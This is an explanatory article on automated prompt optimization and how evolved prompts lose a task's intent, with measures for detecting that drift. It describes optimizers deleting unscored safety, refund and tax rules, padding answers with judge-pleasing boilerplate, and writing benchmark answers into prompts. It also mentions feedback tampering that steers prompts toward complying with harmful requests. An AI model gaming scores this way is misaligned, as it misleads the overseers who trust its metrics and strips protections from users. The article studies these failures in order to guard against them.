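# Keeping Machine-Optimized Prompts Faithful to the Original Task

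## What does it mean for an optimized prompt to stay faithful?

Prompt optimization is the use of a program to improve the instructions, or prompt, given to a language model. Language models produce text in response to text, and they are the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents. A person usually writes the first version of the prompt, called the seed prompt. A prompt optimizer then uses a language model to write new versions, measures how well the prompted model performs with each, and keeps the ones that score highest. Any version this process produces is called an evolved prompt.

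The score, such as the share of test questions that the model answers correctly, is a proxy score because it stands in for the task intent, which is harder to measure. The task intent is what the people who set the task want done, including requirements that they never wrote down or never scored. An evolved prompt can score higher than its seed but serve the task intent worse, for instance because it has lost a safety rule that no test question covered. Drift is movement away from the seed or from the intent. Whether a case of drift does any harm depends on what the prompt should be faithful to, and there is more than one candidate.

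### One round of a prompt optimizer

A current example is GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), an optimizer that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues presented in *GEPA* (2025). *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) sketches the earlier optimizers that led to it. APE had a language model write candidate instructions and scored them, ProTeGi refined prompts using written critiques of their failures, and OPRO proposed new prompts based on earlier ones and their scores.

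One of the tasks in the GEPA experiments is HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The question-answering system searches once, summarizes what it found, and then has a language model write a second search query. The seed prompt for writing that query is "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The experimenters also supplied 150 training examples, 300 validation examples and a feedback function, which is code that returns a score and a written comment on each result. For HotpotQA, the comment lists the relevant documents that the search has not yet retrieved.

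1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool of candidates. At the start the pool contains only the seed.
2. It runs the system with that prompt on three training examples and records the intermediate steps.
3. The feedback function grades the three results and adds its comments.
4. A language model in the role of reviewer receives the current prompt, the records, the grades and the comments. It diagnoses the failures and writes a new prompt.
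5. GEPA runs the same three examples with the new prompt. If the average grade has not risen, the new prompt goes no further.
6. If the average has risen, the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA grades it on all the validation examples.

GEPA repeats these rounds until it uses up its budget of test runs, then returns the candidate with the best average score on the validation examples. In step 4, the reviewing model is always instructed to "infer detailed task description" from the examples and to add to the prompt any specialized facts and successful strategies it finds there. The new prompt's task description therefore comes partly from the old prompt and partly from a model's reading of three graded examples.

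GEPA can build on a prompt other than the current leader. It records which candidates did best on each validation example, discards any that another candidate beats across the board, and samples from the rest with odds that depend on how many examples each one leads. A prompt that handles a few unusual cases well can therefore survive as a parent even if its average score is mediocre, but GEPA chooses the final prompt by average score alone.

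The evolved prompt for the HotpotQA step fills most of a page. It tells the model to look for the broader entity that the first search missed instead of paraphrasing the original question. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the whole system's score on separate test questions rose from 38 to 69 out of 100. The average across all six tasks in the study rose from 53.0 to 65.2.

With the model itself held fixed, the goal that Agrawal and colleagues state comes to

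$$\Pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi),\,m)\big]$$

within a limited number of test runs. Here Π stands for the prompts, x for an input from the range of tasks 𝒯, m for whatever the grader needs (a correct answer, say), Φ for the system that produces the output, and μ for the grade between 0 and 1. The seed prompt does not occur in the formula. It is the place where the search starts, and its influence lasts only as long as successive rewrites happen to carry it forward.

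### Why engineers optimize the text

A model's behavior depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers set during training. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet cannot change the weights, so it can optimize only the text, as Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPLICE*, a paper from Amazon Web Services. Most deployed systems seem to be in this position. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Seventeen of the teams used closed models, and 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without changing its weights.

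Even when the weights are available, optimizing the prompt can take fewer test runs than adjusting the weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, a prompt optimizer, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts weights, on the open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 test runs per task and GEPA about 3,900 on average, yet GEPA had the higher mean score, 54.9 against 48.9. GRPO did better on only one of the six tasks, a set of competition mathematics problems.

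It is less certain how many organizations already let a program rewrite their prompts. Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems and found that only 9% used prompt optimizers in the second half of 2025, while 79% used manual prompt construction. The sample probably leans toward the researchers' own professional networks. Since then, the big platforms have made optimization a product feature. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Optimizer in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) announced a service that tests an agent, rewrites its instructions and ranks the results. One command then deploys the top-ranked version. By November, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), Microsoft had linked the optimizer to records of agents' real work, although the optimizer was still in preview. Strands Agents' *Introducing Harness Optimizer*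 presents an open-source library for the same purpose. In the abstract of the QCon AI talk *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026), Victor Dibia of Microsoft Research says the motive is that editing by hand works for one agent but becomes untenable for a fleet.

Some companies mix the two approaches. At the digital bank Nubank, where Gupta and colleagues work, GEPA tunes the prompts of the LLM judges that grade the customer-support agents' replies, while human experts edit the agents' prompts.

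### Wording, meaning and intent

Consider an invented online shop for kitchen appliances, which runs a support assistant on this seed prompt:

> You are the support assistant of an online shop for kitchen appliances. Be friendly and brief.
> Look up the customer's order before you answer questions about it.
> Never promise a refund. Pass refund requests to the refunds team.
> Give no advice about electrical faults. Refer the customer to a qualified technician.
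> End every reply with a line that reads "Status: open", "Status: solved" or "Status: passed on".

The refund rule, the electrical rule and the status line are contract clauses, parts of the prompt that must hold whatever else changes. The prompt doesn't give the shop's reasons for them. A member of staff has to answer for every refund, nobody should get an electric shock from following the assistant's advice, and another program reads the status line to sort the conversations.

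An evolved version can be faithful to the wording of the seed by keeping the same words. It can be faithful to the meaning, so that a careful reader would find every requirement of the seed in it, however they are phrased. And it can be faithful to the task intent, so that the assistant does what the shop wants. Four possible edits show how a version can be faithful in one sense but not another.

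| Edit | Wording | Meaning | Task intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund rule becomes: "Refunds are for the refunds team to decide. Hand over every request, and do not tell a customer that the money will come." | lost | kept | kept |
| The refund rule becomes: "Never promise a refund without looking up the order. Pass other refund requests to the refunds team." | kept | lost | lost |
| Every rule stays as it is, and a new line reads: "Tell customers who want their money back that refunds usually arrive within five working days." | kept | kept | lost |
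| The electrical rule becomes: "Give no advice about electrical faults, except to unplug an appliance that smokes or sparks. Refer the customer to a qualified technician." | kept | changed | kept |

The edit about looking up the order only adds six words, but it turns a ban into a permission, because an assistant that has found the order may now promise the money. A word-by-word comparison would rate this edit as much safer than the paraphrase in the top row, which replaces nearly all the words but keeps every requirement.

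The line about five working days is harder to classify. It contradicts no rule, and an assistant that repeats it has, strictly speaking, promised nothing. But one could argue that it changes the meaning of the prompt as a whole, because the customer will hear a promise and the staff in effect no longer make the decision.

The seed's electrical rule is itself flawed. Read literally, it forbids the assistant to tell someone to unplug a smoking toaster, which the shop surely never intended, so the evolved prompt is right to depart from it. Many seeds are also too sparse for their wording to be worth preserving. In Microsoft's demonstration, the starting instruction is just "You are a helpful customer support agent", and the optimizer added return periods, warranty terms and limits on electrical and medical advice. A prompt optimized from a seed like that, or from GEPA's one-liner, can only be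 faithful to the intent behind it.

A prompt can also keep its meaning and still change a model's behavior in a way that no reader would predict. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for prompts that make a model fail at competition mathematics, on condition that the prompt did not contradict the task and still contained everything needed to solve it. The resulting prompt kept the task description and the rule about the answer format, and added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The accuracy of GPT-5 Mini on 30 problems, with five attempts at each, fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the format rule instead of an answer. An ordinary optimizer would have discarded this prompt because of its low score, so the experiment does not show that this kind of drift is common. It does show that a model can stop meeting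 a task's requirements even when a human reader can still find all of them in the prompt.

Gupta and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem when they switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-4.1 had looked up customer data before replying, although the prompt did not explicitly tell it to. GPT-5 followed instructions more strictly and skipped the lookup unless the prompt required it. The team restored the old behavior by adding one directive, so they had to change the wording to keep the intent.

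### Why a score covers only part of the intent

Suppose the appliance shop tests its assistant on 200 past conversations, and an LLM judge marks each as solved or not solved. In 30 of them the customer wants a refund. With the seed prompt, the assistant passes all 30 to the refunds team, and the judge counts none as solved. The assistant solves 120 of the other 170, for a score of 0.60. Then the optimizer tries the edit that lets the assistant promise a refund once it has looked up the order. The assistant now promises refunds in 24 of the 30 conversations, the judge counts those as solved, and the score rises to 0.72. The optimizer treats the edit as a clear improvement and builds further edits on it. In a stress test modeled on production prompts, Acharya and colleagues saw real optimizers trade away contract clauses for a higher score.

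The shop could tell the judge to penalize forbidden promises. Similarly, the score for PUPA, another of the six tasks in the GEPA study, is based on both the quality of an answer and how much personal information leaks to an outside model. But someone first has to think of the requirement and find a way to measure it, and the prompt never included the reasons behind the shop's rules.

An optimizer can also delete rules that matter only in rare cases. Acharya and colleagues distinguish the average grade over every input the prompt might receive, which nobody can compute, from the average over the examples at hand. If a rule matters in one conversation out of a thousand, a random sample of 300 conversations, the size of GEPA's validation set for HotpotQA, will include no such conversation about 74% of the time. The optimizer can then delete the rule without changing the score. More examples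 would narrow the gap between the two averages, but they wouldn't fix the refund promises, which would score just as well over a million conversations as over 200.

The grading is also imperfect. Even after GEPA had tuned the prompts of Gupta and colleagues' LLM judges, the four judges with reported results agreed with the majority vote of three human analysts on only 73% to 89% of the test cases. Some measures can also improve when the agent hasn't. Satisfaction with an AI support agent goes up if the agent hands difficult cases and frustrated customers to human staff and keeps the easy ones, so it helps that Nubank also tracks the share of cases resolved without a human.

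Teams without a test set may end up with a score derived from the seed prompt. Microsoft provides a command that generates both the test tasks and the grading criteria from an agent's existing instructions. Its published example has 15 tasks and six criteria whose weights total 33, including 10 for policy compliance and 3 for safety boundaries. If the overall score is the weighted mean of the six, a rewrite that lost every safety point would lower the score by at most 0.09, and gains on other criteria could easily offset that. A requirement missing from the agent's instructions is unlikely to appear in any of the 15 tasks.

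## How do optimized prompts lose the original intent?

Field reports and experiments from 2025 and 2026 document several ways an optimizer can end up keeping edits that undermine the task's intent. Obeying a rule may lower the score, so removing the rule raises it. The scoring program may have bugs, or the reference answers may be wrong. The grader may reward an answer's phrasing. An edit that fixes a few failures may also break cases that the old prompt handled well.

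### Obeying a rule lowers the score

The appliance shop's refund rule was at risk because following it lowered the assistant's score. Rules that don't lower the score seem safer. In the stress test by Acharya and colleagues, the optimizers dropped a business rule that lost points on 26% of the examples but left the other contract clauses intact.

The loss may not be visible in the prompt's text. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested the prompt optimizers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. The seed prompt for their question-answering tasks stated four requirements: reply with only a single JSON object (a text format that other programs can read), cite the titles of the supporting paragraphs, write "UNANSWERABLE" if the context lacks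 the answer, and keep the answer to 20 words. The score measured only whether answers were correct.

On HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19% with the seed prompt to between 41% and 54%, depending on the optimizer. In 61 of 63 checks, the evolved prompt still contained the key phrase of a requirement, but violations of the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 percentage points.

Han and Kim then looked for the reason and found that the evolved prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, even though they still included the instruction to output nothing else. The experiment capped every response at 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so 14% to 47% of responses broke off before any answer appeared. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count such responses as violating every content requirement. When they raised the cap to 1,024 tokens, every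 response contained a readable JSON object, the model followed the other three rules about as well as it had with the seed prompt, and accuracy rose further. But the reasoning still came first in 26% to 62% of responses, compared with 3% for the seed prompt.

The optimizers weakened the format rule, probably because following it lowered scores. Models tend to answer multi-step questions like those in HotpotQA better when they can reason in writing first, although Han and Kim did not test that explanation separately. They also looked for key phrases by simple text matching, which cannot detect a new sentence that contradicts an old rule. The seed prompt also broke the strict format rule in about 90% of its HotpotQA responses, mostly because the model put a code fence (marks that set off program text) around the object. A program can easily strip a fence, but a paragraph of reasoning makes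 a strict parser fail.

The evidence also comes mainly from one task. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about single passages, the evolved prompts slightly improved compliance with the "UNANSWERABLE" rule. Han and Kim used one task model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and much smaller search budgets than the optimizers' developers did.

### The program that computes the score is faulty

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) catalogs eleven kinds of evaluation failure from several months of running prompt optimizers on commercial contracts, compliance checks and code reviews. Wahi calls the resulting system PROCTOR. The catalog is one author's field report on one production environment, which used a single family of models and internal software that outsiders cannot rerun. The ten test suites range from 9 to 100 cases, most have fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Wahi noted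 the failures while pursuing other goals, so the catalog shows that they occurred but not how common they are.

One failure came from an early prototype that tuned the prompt of an LLM judge. The judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and the optimizer tried to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings by human experts. The measure was the mean absolute error,

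$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat{y}_i - y_i\right|$$

where ŷ is the judge's rating of a codebase, y is the reference rating and N is the number of ratings. Lower is better. The prototype then went through these steps:

1. The optimizing model, whose job was to rewrite the judge's prompt, returned a version with the placeholder "...Core Rubrics..." where the entire scoring rubric had been.
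2. The judge answered the prompt it received. With no rubric to apply, it wrote loose prose that contained none of the expected rating fields.
3. The parser, the code that extracts ratings from the judge's reply, found no ratings and raised errors. The error-handling code caught them and silently entered a default rating of 3 for every quality.
4. The scoring code compared the 3s with the reference ratings. The error came out at 0.92, down from 0.96 with the original prompt.
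5. The selection step promoted the prompt with the lower error, which was the one without a rubric.

Each component worked as designed. A default rating is a reasonable precaution if one reply in a hundred is malformed, since it keeps that reply from halting a long run. Here every reply was malformed, so the whole result came from the default rating.

Giving every codebase the same rating can produce a lower average error than judging each one. Suppose that experts rate five codebases 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge's errors total 6, for a mean of 1.2. Rating every codebase 3 gives errors that total 5, for a mean of 1.0, even though it cannot distinguish the best codebase from the worst. According to Wahi, the original judge did tend to give scattered 4s and 5s, while the human ratings were closer to 3.

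The 0.04 improvement is small enough that a second run might have reversed it. Still, a prompt with no rubric should never have come close. Wahi does not explain where the placeholder came from, but it looks like the shorthand language models often write in place of a long passage they are supposed to leave unchanged. Wahi is also inconsistent about how the problem was found. The description of the incident credits only a human audit, but the tally of edits stopped by PROCTOR's automatic gates includes it.

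Faulty scoring can also cause a good edit to be rejected. In another of Wahi's cases, a rewritten prompt changed the output format from a single JSON object to a list of findings. The agent's findings were correct, but the scoring script was written for an object and crashed on the list. Depending on the setup, the crash either stopped the run or was recorded as a 0% pass rate, which led the system to discard the edit.

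### The reference answers are wrong

The labels for PROCTOR's compliance suites start with human contract reviewers, who decide whether a clause breaks a policy, mark the relevant text and write down their reasons. A separate program converts these records into the reference labels for the tests. One such label cost an agent its tax rules:

1. An agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction.
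2. The conversion program looked for a particular piece of text in the metadata of each record. Where that text was missing, the program entered "non-violative", even if the reviewer's own comment described a violation. The faulty agreement therefore went into the test suite as compliant.
3. The agent, whose prompt contained tax-compliance rules, reported the missing clauses. This was the correct answer.
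4. The judge compared the answer with the label and marked it as a false positive.
5. The optimizer, whose job was to remove the causes of failures, diagnosed the tax warning as the thing to fix. It deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt.
6. Without those rules the agent agreed better with the labels, so its score improved.

The only mistake was the default in the conversion program, though the code ran as written. The agent applied its rules, the judge applied the label, and the optimizer removed a recorded error, so anyone looking only at the score would have seen progress.

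The case also shows why a wrong label does much more harm in an optimization loop than in a one-off test. In a one-off test with 17 cases, the size of several of the compliance suites, a wrong label would distort the result by about six percentage points. Once an optimizer acts on the label, the agent no longer warns about missing tax clauses in any agreement it reads. Presumably no correctly labeled case in the suite depended on the tax rules, or deleting them would have lowered the score elsewhere. Wahi concludes that optimization follows an evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out.

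A more controlled experiment supports part of this. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) sorted tasks on the code-hosting platform GitLab into groups, including tasks that a better prompt could solve, impossible tasks that always fail, and flaky tasks that fail intermittently because the request is ambiguous or the judge is unreliable. When GEPA ran on a mixture of solvable and easy tasks, it reached near-perfect accuracy, but adding impossible or flaky tasks held back its progress on the solvable ones. A test case with a wrong label is much like an impossible task, because correct answers always fail and the optimizer keeps receiving feedback that no good edit can resolve. The experiment measured progress on the training tasks, so it doesn't show how well the optimized prompts transfer to new tasks.

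Attackers can also corrupt the feedback. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that tampering with feedback can steer an optimizer toward prompts that make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### The grader rewards the way an answer is phrased

In PROCTOR's compliance suites, an LLM judge also checks whether the agent's explanation of a finding matches the human reviewer's. This judge could be rigid. In one case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent reasoned that the contractor does not control revenue, while the reviewer had written that the document was the wrong type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

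The optimizer raised the score by changing the agent's prompt so that every explanation came with a fixed preamble full of vocabulary the judge favored. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

People who read the agent's output now get the same boilerplate around every finding, and a high score no longer indicates sound reasoning. The edit arguably did a little good, since the judge had been failing some sound explanations. In the follow-up paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) treats the stock phrases as evidence of exploitation, meaning that the score rose without better work, and the deleted tax rules as evidence of capability regression, meaning that the work got worse. Wahi adds that neither incident is a controlled estimate of how quality changes as optimization continues.

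Prompts can also lose the original intent when ordinary code does the grading. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) optimized 148 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. TextGrad turned one request for "at least 50" sentences into a demand for "exactly 65". This adds a safety margin, because a model that falls ten sentences short still passes the check. But the original request allowed 52 sentences or 90, and the optimized prompt rules out both. Other optimized prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words that the original task allowed.

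To estimate how common such changes were, Singhal and colleagues had an LLM judge look for prompts that game the criteria. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts, 37% of those from PrefPO, their own optimizer, and 13% of the original, unoptimized prompts. The judge evidently raises some false alarms, so the difference between the two optimizers is more informative than either percentage.

An optimizer can also fill a prompt with notes about the test itself. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA rewrote the system prompt of an agent that works through Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and then to 195 after a second phase. Besides a general checklist, GEPA added lessons for five named benchmark tasks, including exact file paths, literal error messages and, for one task, the output text that the checking program searches for.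 These notes may well be accurate, and some describe real requirements of the tasks. But the agent has to read all of them even when it works on a new task, and a higher score on the five named tasks is weak evidence that it has become better at command-line work in general.

### Repairs to a few failures break other cases

All the cases so far involve a score that is incomplete or wrong. A prompt can also lose useful instructions when the score is sound, because each rewrite is based on only a few examples (three in GEPA).

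Suppose in one of three conversations the appliance shop's assistant asked for an order number when the customer only wanted to know how to descale a kettle. The reviewing model adds the line "Answer questions about products directly, without asking for an order." The three conversations now go better, and the edit joins the pool. But a customer who asks whether a kettle is still under warranty is also asking about a product, and the assistant now replies without looking up the date of purchase. The validation examples will reveal this problem only if enough of them concern warranties.

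Wahi reports that, in roughly fifty rounds of optimization, six edits lowered a pass rate after an LLM reviewer had read and approved them. The worst edit, which Wahi does not describe, lowered one suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, and PROCTOR then reversed it. If this was the nine-case suite that normally scored 88.9%, the agent went from passing eight cases to passing three.

Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, trace this kind of loss to the feedback. In many optimizers, one model call criticizes the wrong answers in a batch and another rewrites the prompt accordingly. The critique doesn't identify the instructions that produced the right answers, so the rewrite may drop them and a later round may have to rediscover them.

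The researchers' main evidence comes from taking prompts already optimized for GPT-3.5-turbo and using them with GPT-4o on five reasoning tasks. They compared these prompts with short default prompts, then ran 15 rounds of PromptAgent, an optimizer that learns from errors, on each set. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Task | Transferred prompt, before → after | Default prompt, before → after |
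|---|---|---|
| Judging what caused an event | 74.2 → 73.8 | 71.8 → 73.4 |
| Naming shapes from drawing code | 58.2 → 75.1 | 54.8 → 79.0 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 95.8 → 92.3 | 92.9 → 95.2 |
| Similarity of biomedical sentences | 72.2 → 76.1 | 69.9 → 76.7 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 80.3 → 78.7 | 79.3 → 80.0 |

The transferred prompts were initially more accurate than the default prompts on all five tasks. After optimization, the default prompts were more accurate on four of them, and the difference was statistically significant on two (shapes and penguins). On three tasks, the transferred prompts were less accurate than before PromptAgent changed them.

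Davari and colleagues call this instruction loss, but the table records accuracy, not deleted instructions. The test sets were also small, with 40 to 200 questions. Another possible explanation is that the old instructions suited GPT-3.5-turbo and gave the search a poor starting point with GPT-4o. But when the researchers also gave the optimizer notes on which parts of the prompt had been working, the transferred prompts finished with higher accuracy on all five tasks. If the old instructions had been a handicap, protecting them should have lowered accuracy.

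## How can drift from intent be measured?

A good measure of drift should rate a harmful edit as worse than a harmless one. Two edits to the appliance shop's refund rule provide a simple test. The seed prompt contains "Never promise a refund. Pass refund requests to the refunds team." One edit replaces "Never" with "Always", which reverses the rule. The other paraphrases the rule faithfully: "Refunds are for the refunds team to decide. Hand over every request, and do not tell a customer that the money will come."

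### Wording

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a value between 0 and 1:

$$d_{\text{edit}}(p_0,p)=\frac{\operatorname{lev}(p_0,p)}{\max(|p_0|,|p|)}$$

Here p₀ is the seed prompt, p the evolved prompt, lev the number of word edits and |p| the number of words in p. Lexical overlap compares the sets of distinct words W₀ and W in the two texts, and its most common form is the Jaccard similarity:

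$$J(p_0,p)=\frac{|W_0\cap W|}{|W_0\cup W|}$$

The reversed refund rule differs from the original in one word out of 11, which gives an edit distance of 0.09, and its lexical overlap is 0.82. The paraphrase needs 22 word edits, which gives a distance of 0.96 and an overlap of 0.19. Both measures therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original than the paraphrase, even though only the paraphrase keeps the meaning. Over the shop's whole 67-word prompt, the reversal changes 1.5% of the words.

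Lexical overlap also ignores word order. The shop's second rule is "Look up the customer's order before you answer questions about it." The sentence "Answer questions about the customer's order before you look it up" uses exactly the same 11 words, so the overlap is a perfect 1, even though an assistant following it would answer before looking up the order. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring systems that improve themselves, compares how often each word occurs in two responses using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which would also show no change here. Edit distance does detect the swap, which takes seven word edits.

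*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies Jaccard similarity to a model's outputs and treats differences in wording as a conservative lower bound on drift. That reasoning doesn't apply to prompts, because rewording a prompt may change nothing that matters, while a reworded output is itself a change in behavior.

Wording measures are still useful as a quick check for large losses. When PROCTOR's early prototype replaced an entire rubric with a placeholder, even a word count would have revealed the loss.

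### Meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The semantic distance between two prompts with embeddings e₀ and e is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d_{\text{sem}}(p_0,p)=1-\frac{e_0\cdot e}{\lVert e_0\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

SAHOO divides the result by two, so a limit of 0.1 in SAHOO allows as much drift as a limit of 0.2 on the undivided result.

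Embeddings handle paraphrases better than word counts do, but they are poor at negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters gave the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine embedding models scored the original sentence as more similar to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. One model gave a cosine similarity of 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

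The models handled negation better on a larger set of sentence pairs, which Cao took from a standard benchmark and grouped by how similar people had judged them. For the closest paraphrases, the models rated the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the negation was in about 77% of cases. For looser paraphrases, where some details differ, they did no better than chance. Cao improved the models' handling of negation by giving more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to it.

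The problem is worse in longer texts, because one word contributes little to the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about grant funding that "may be available" with a version that says "may very well be available", and reports a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. An optimizer that reverses one rule in a prompt of several pages would presumably move the embedding even less.

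The same similarity score can also mean different things in different models. Cao found that most models gave scores of 0.2 to 0.8 to sentence pairs that people considered unrelated, while one family of models gave them 0.6 to 1. A threshold copied from another system may therefore accept almost everything or almost nothing.

### The verdict of an LLM judge

An LLM judge can read the original and optimized prompts and answer questions that no formula handles, such as whether they ask for the same thing or which rules an edit changed. Its verdict depends on which model is the judge. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a system that rewrites user prompts in different styles, and compares LLM judges on whether 100 rewrites kept the user's intent. Agreement between the system's main judge and the others, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from about 0.2 to 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected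 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

LLM judges are also much better at detecting what a text contains than what it lacks. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied judges that check AI-written clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact that the transcript established, and in 202 it contained something added or altered.

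The researchers tested eight judge designs, which combined three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged once or eight times. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean copy, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

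In practice, a judge has no clean copy to compare with. Given one note at a time, the strongest design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes. Rewording the judge's instructions, taking more votes and optimizing the judge's prompt with GEPA all failed to produce a usable detector under the original settings, which did not let the judge reason before answering.

Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, because a judge can check the passage that contains an invented claim but has no passage to check when something is omitted. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A pipeline built this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single GEPA-written prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, once the model had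 room to reason. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions.

Judges of edited prompts may have the same weakness, but Fox and colleagues did not test prompts. Their judges had to compare a conversation with a summary of it, which is harder than comparing two versions of one document. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to the prompt setting. It gave 14 models a poem, a number sequence or a code change alongside a copy with about a tenth of the elements removed, and asked which were missing. The best model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and falsely reported elements, averaged 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on code changes. Three of the models were also asked to find inserted lines, and they scored at least 86%. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single clause lost from a prompt may be especially hard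 to detect.

The newest of those models came out in the first half of 2025, and later ones may do much better. But *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same imbalance when GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers. It detected wrong entries more often than it raised false alarms about them, but this was not true for missing entries. It was more willing than smaller models to propose additions, but no better at finding the right ones.

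For prompts there is a partial remedy. An ordinary file-comparison program finds every deleted line without error, so a judge is needed only when the optimizer has also reworded the text. And a seed prompt is already close to a list of instructions. A team can split it into K clauses and ask the judge about each one separately, which gives a retention score

$$R(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

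where v is 1 if the judge finds that clause in the evolved prompt and 0 if not. This is the list-and-check procedure that helped with clinical notes, though no one seems to have measured how well it works on optimized prompts.

Partial deletions would probably remain a problem. Both methods from Fox and colleagues failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere. Similarly, if an optimizer deletes "Never promise a refund" but keeps "Pass refund requests to the refunds team", a judge could easily conclude that the refund rule is still there.

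### Lost successes

The remaining measures look at what the model does with each prompt. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, present an optimizer called HAPO, which splits a prompt into segments, estimates how much each contributes to errors and edits the weakest. They define drift as damage to cases that the previous version solved. If S is the set of cases that the prompt solved in round t − 1, and F is the subset of these that the new prompt fails, then

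$$\text{Retention}(t)=\frac{|S_{t-1}\setminus F_t|}{|S_{t-1}|},\qquad \text{Drift}(t)=1-\text{Retention}(t)$$

Suppose the shop's assistant solves 120 of 200 test conversations, and an edit to its prompt fixes 24 of the failures but breaks 12 of the successes. The score rises from 0.60 to 0.66, so the optimizer would normally keep the edit. The drift is 12/120, or 10%. HAPO stops the search when drift exceeds 10%.

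HAPO had the highest accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, ahead of optimizers such as OPRO and TextGrad. But Chen and colleagues report no drift values and did not run HAPO without the stopping rule, so the results cannot show whether the rule preserved anything or whether the gains came from other parts of the method.

The threshold may also be too fine for the data. HAPO uses a random 3% of each task. In BBH, one of its benchmarks, tasks have about 250 questions, so the sample is seven or eight questions. If HAPO measures drift on that sample, failing a single previously solved question means a drift of more than 10%.

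Small losses can also accumulate, because each round compares the new prompt only with its predecessor. An optimizer that lost 8% of the solved cases in each of five rounds, and recovered none of them, would never cross the threshold but would keep only about 66% of the original successes. Comparing every version with the seed as well would reveal the loss.

Counting lost successes also can't show whether the assistant still follows rules that the score doesn't reward. Before the edit, the judge had counted none of the 30 refund conversations as solved. These conversations therefore had no successes to lose when the assistant began to promise refunds, and HAPO's drift measure would be zero as long as the other conversations went as before.

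### Behavioral divergence

Another approach is to ignore right and wrong, and to measure how far the model's outputs have changed. For each input, a prompted model assigns a probability to every possible output. Wahi measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$d(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

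Here π₀ is the model's behavior with the old prompt, π its behavior with the new one, x an input from the expected range 𝒟 and y an output. This quantity is zero only if the two prompts lead to the same distribution of outputs. Wahi uses it to limit how far a score can come to overstate real quality, assuming the scoring errors are bounded. Limiting the size of edits does not limit this quantity because, as Wahi notes, a one-line instruction can change behavior substantially while a long addition can have little effect.

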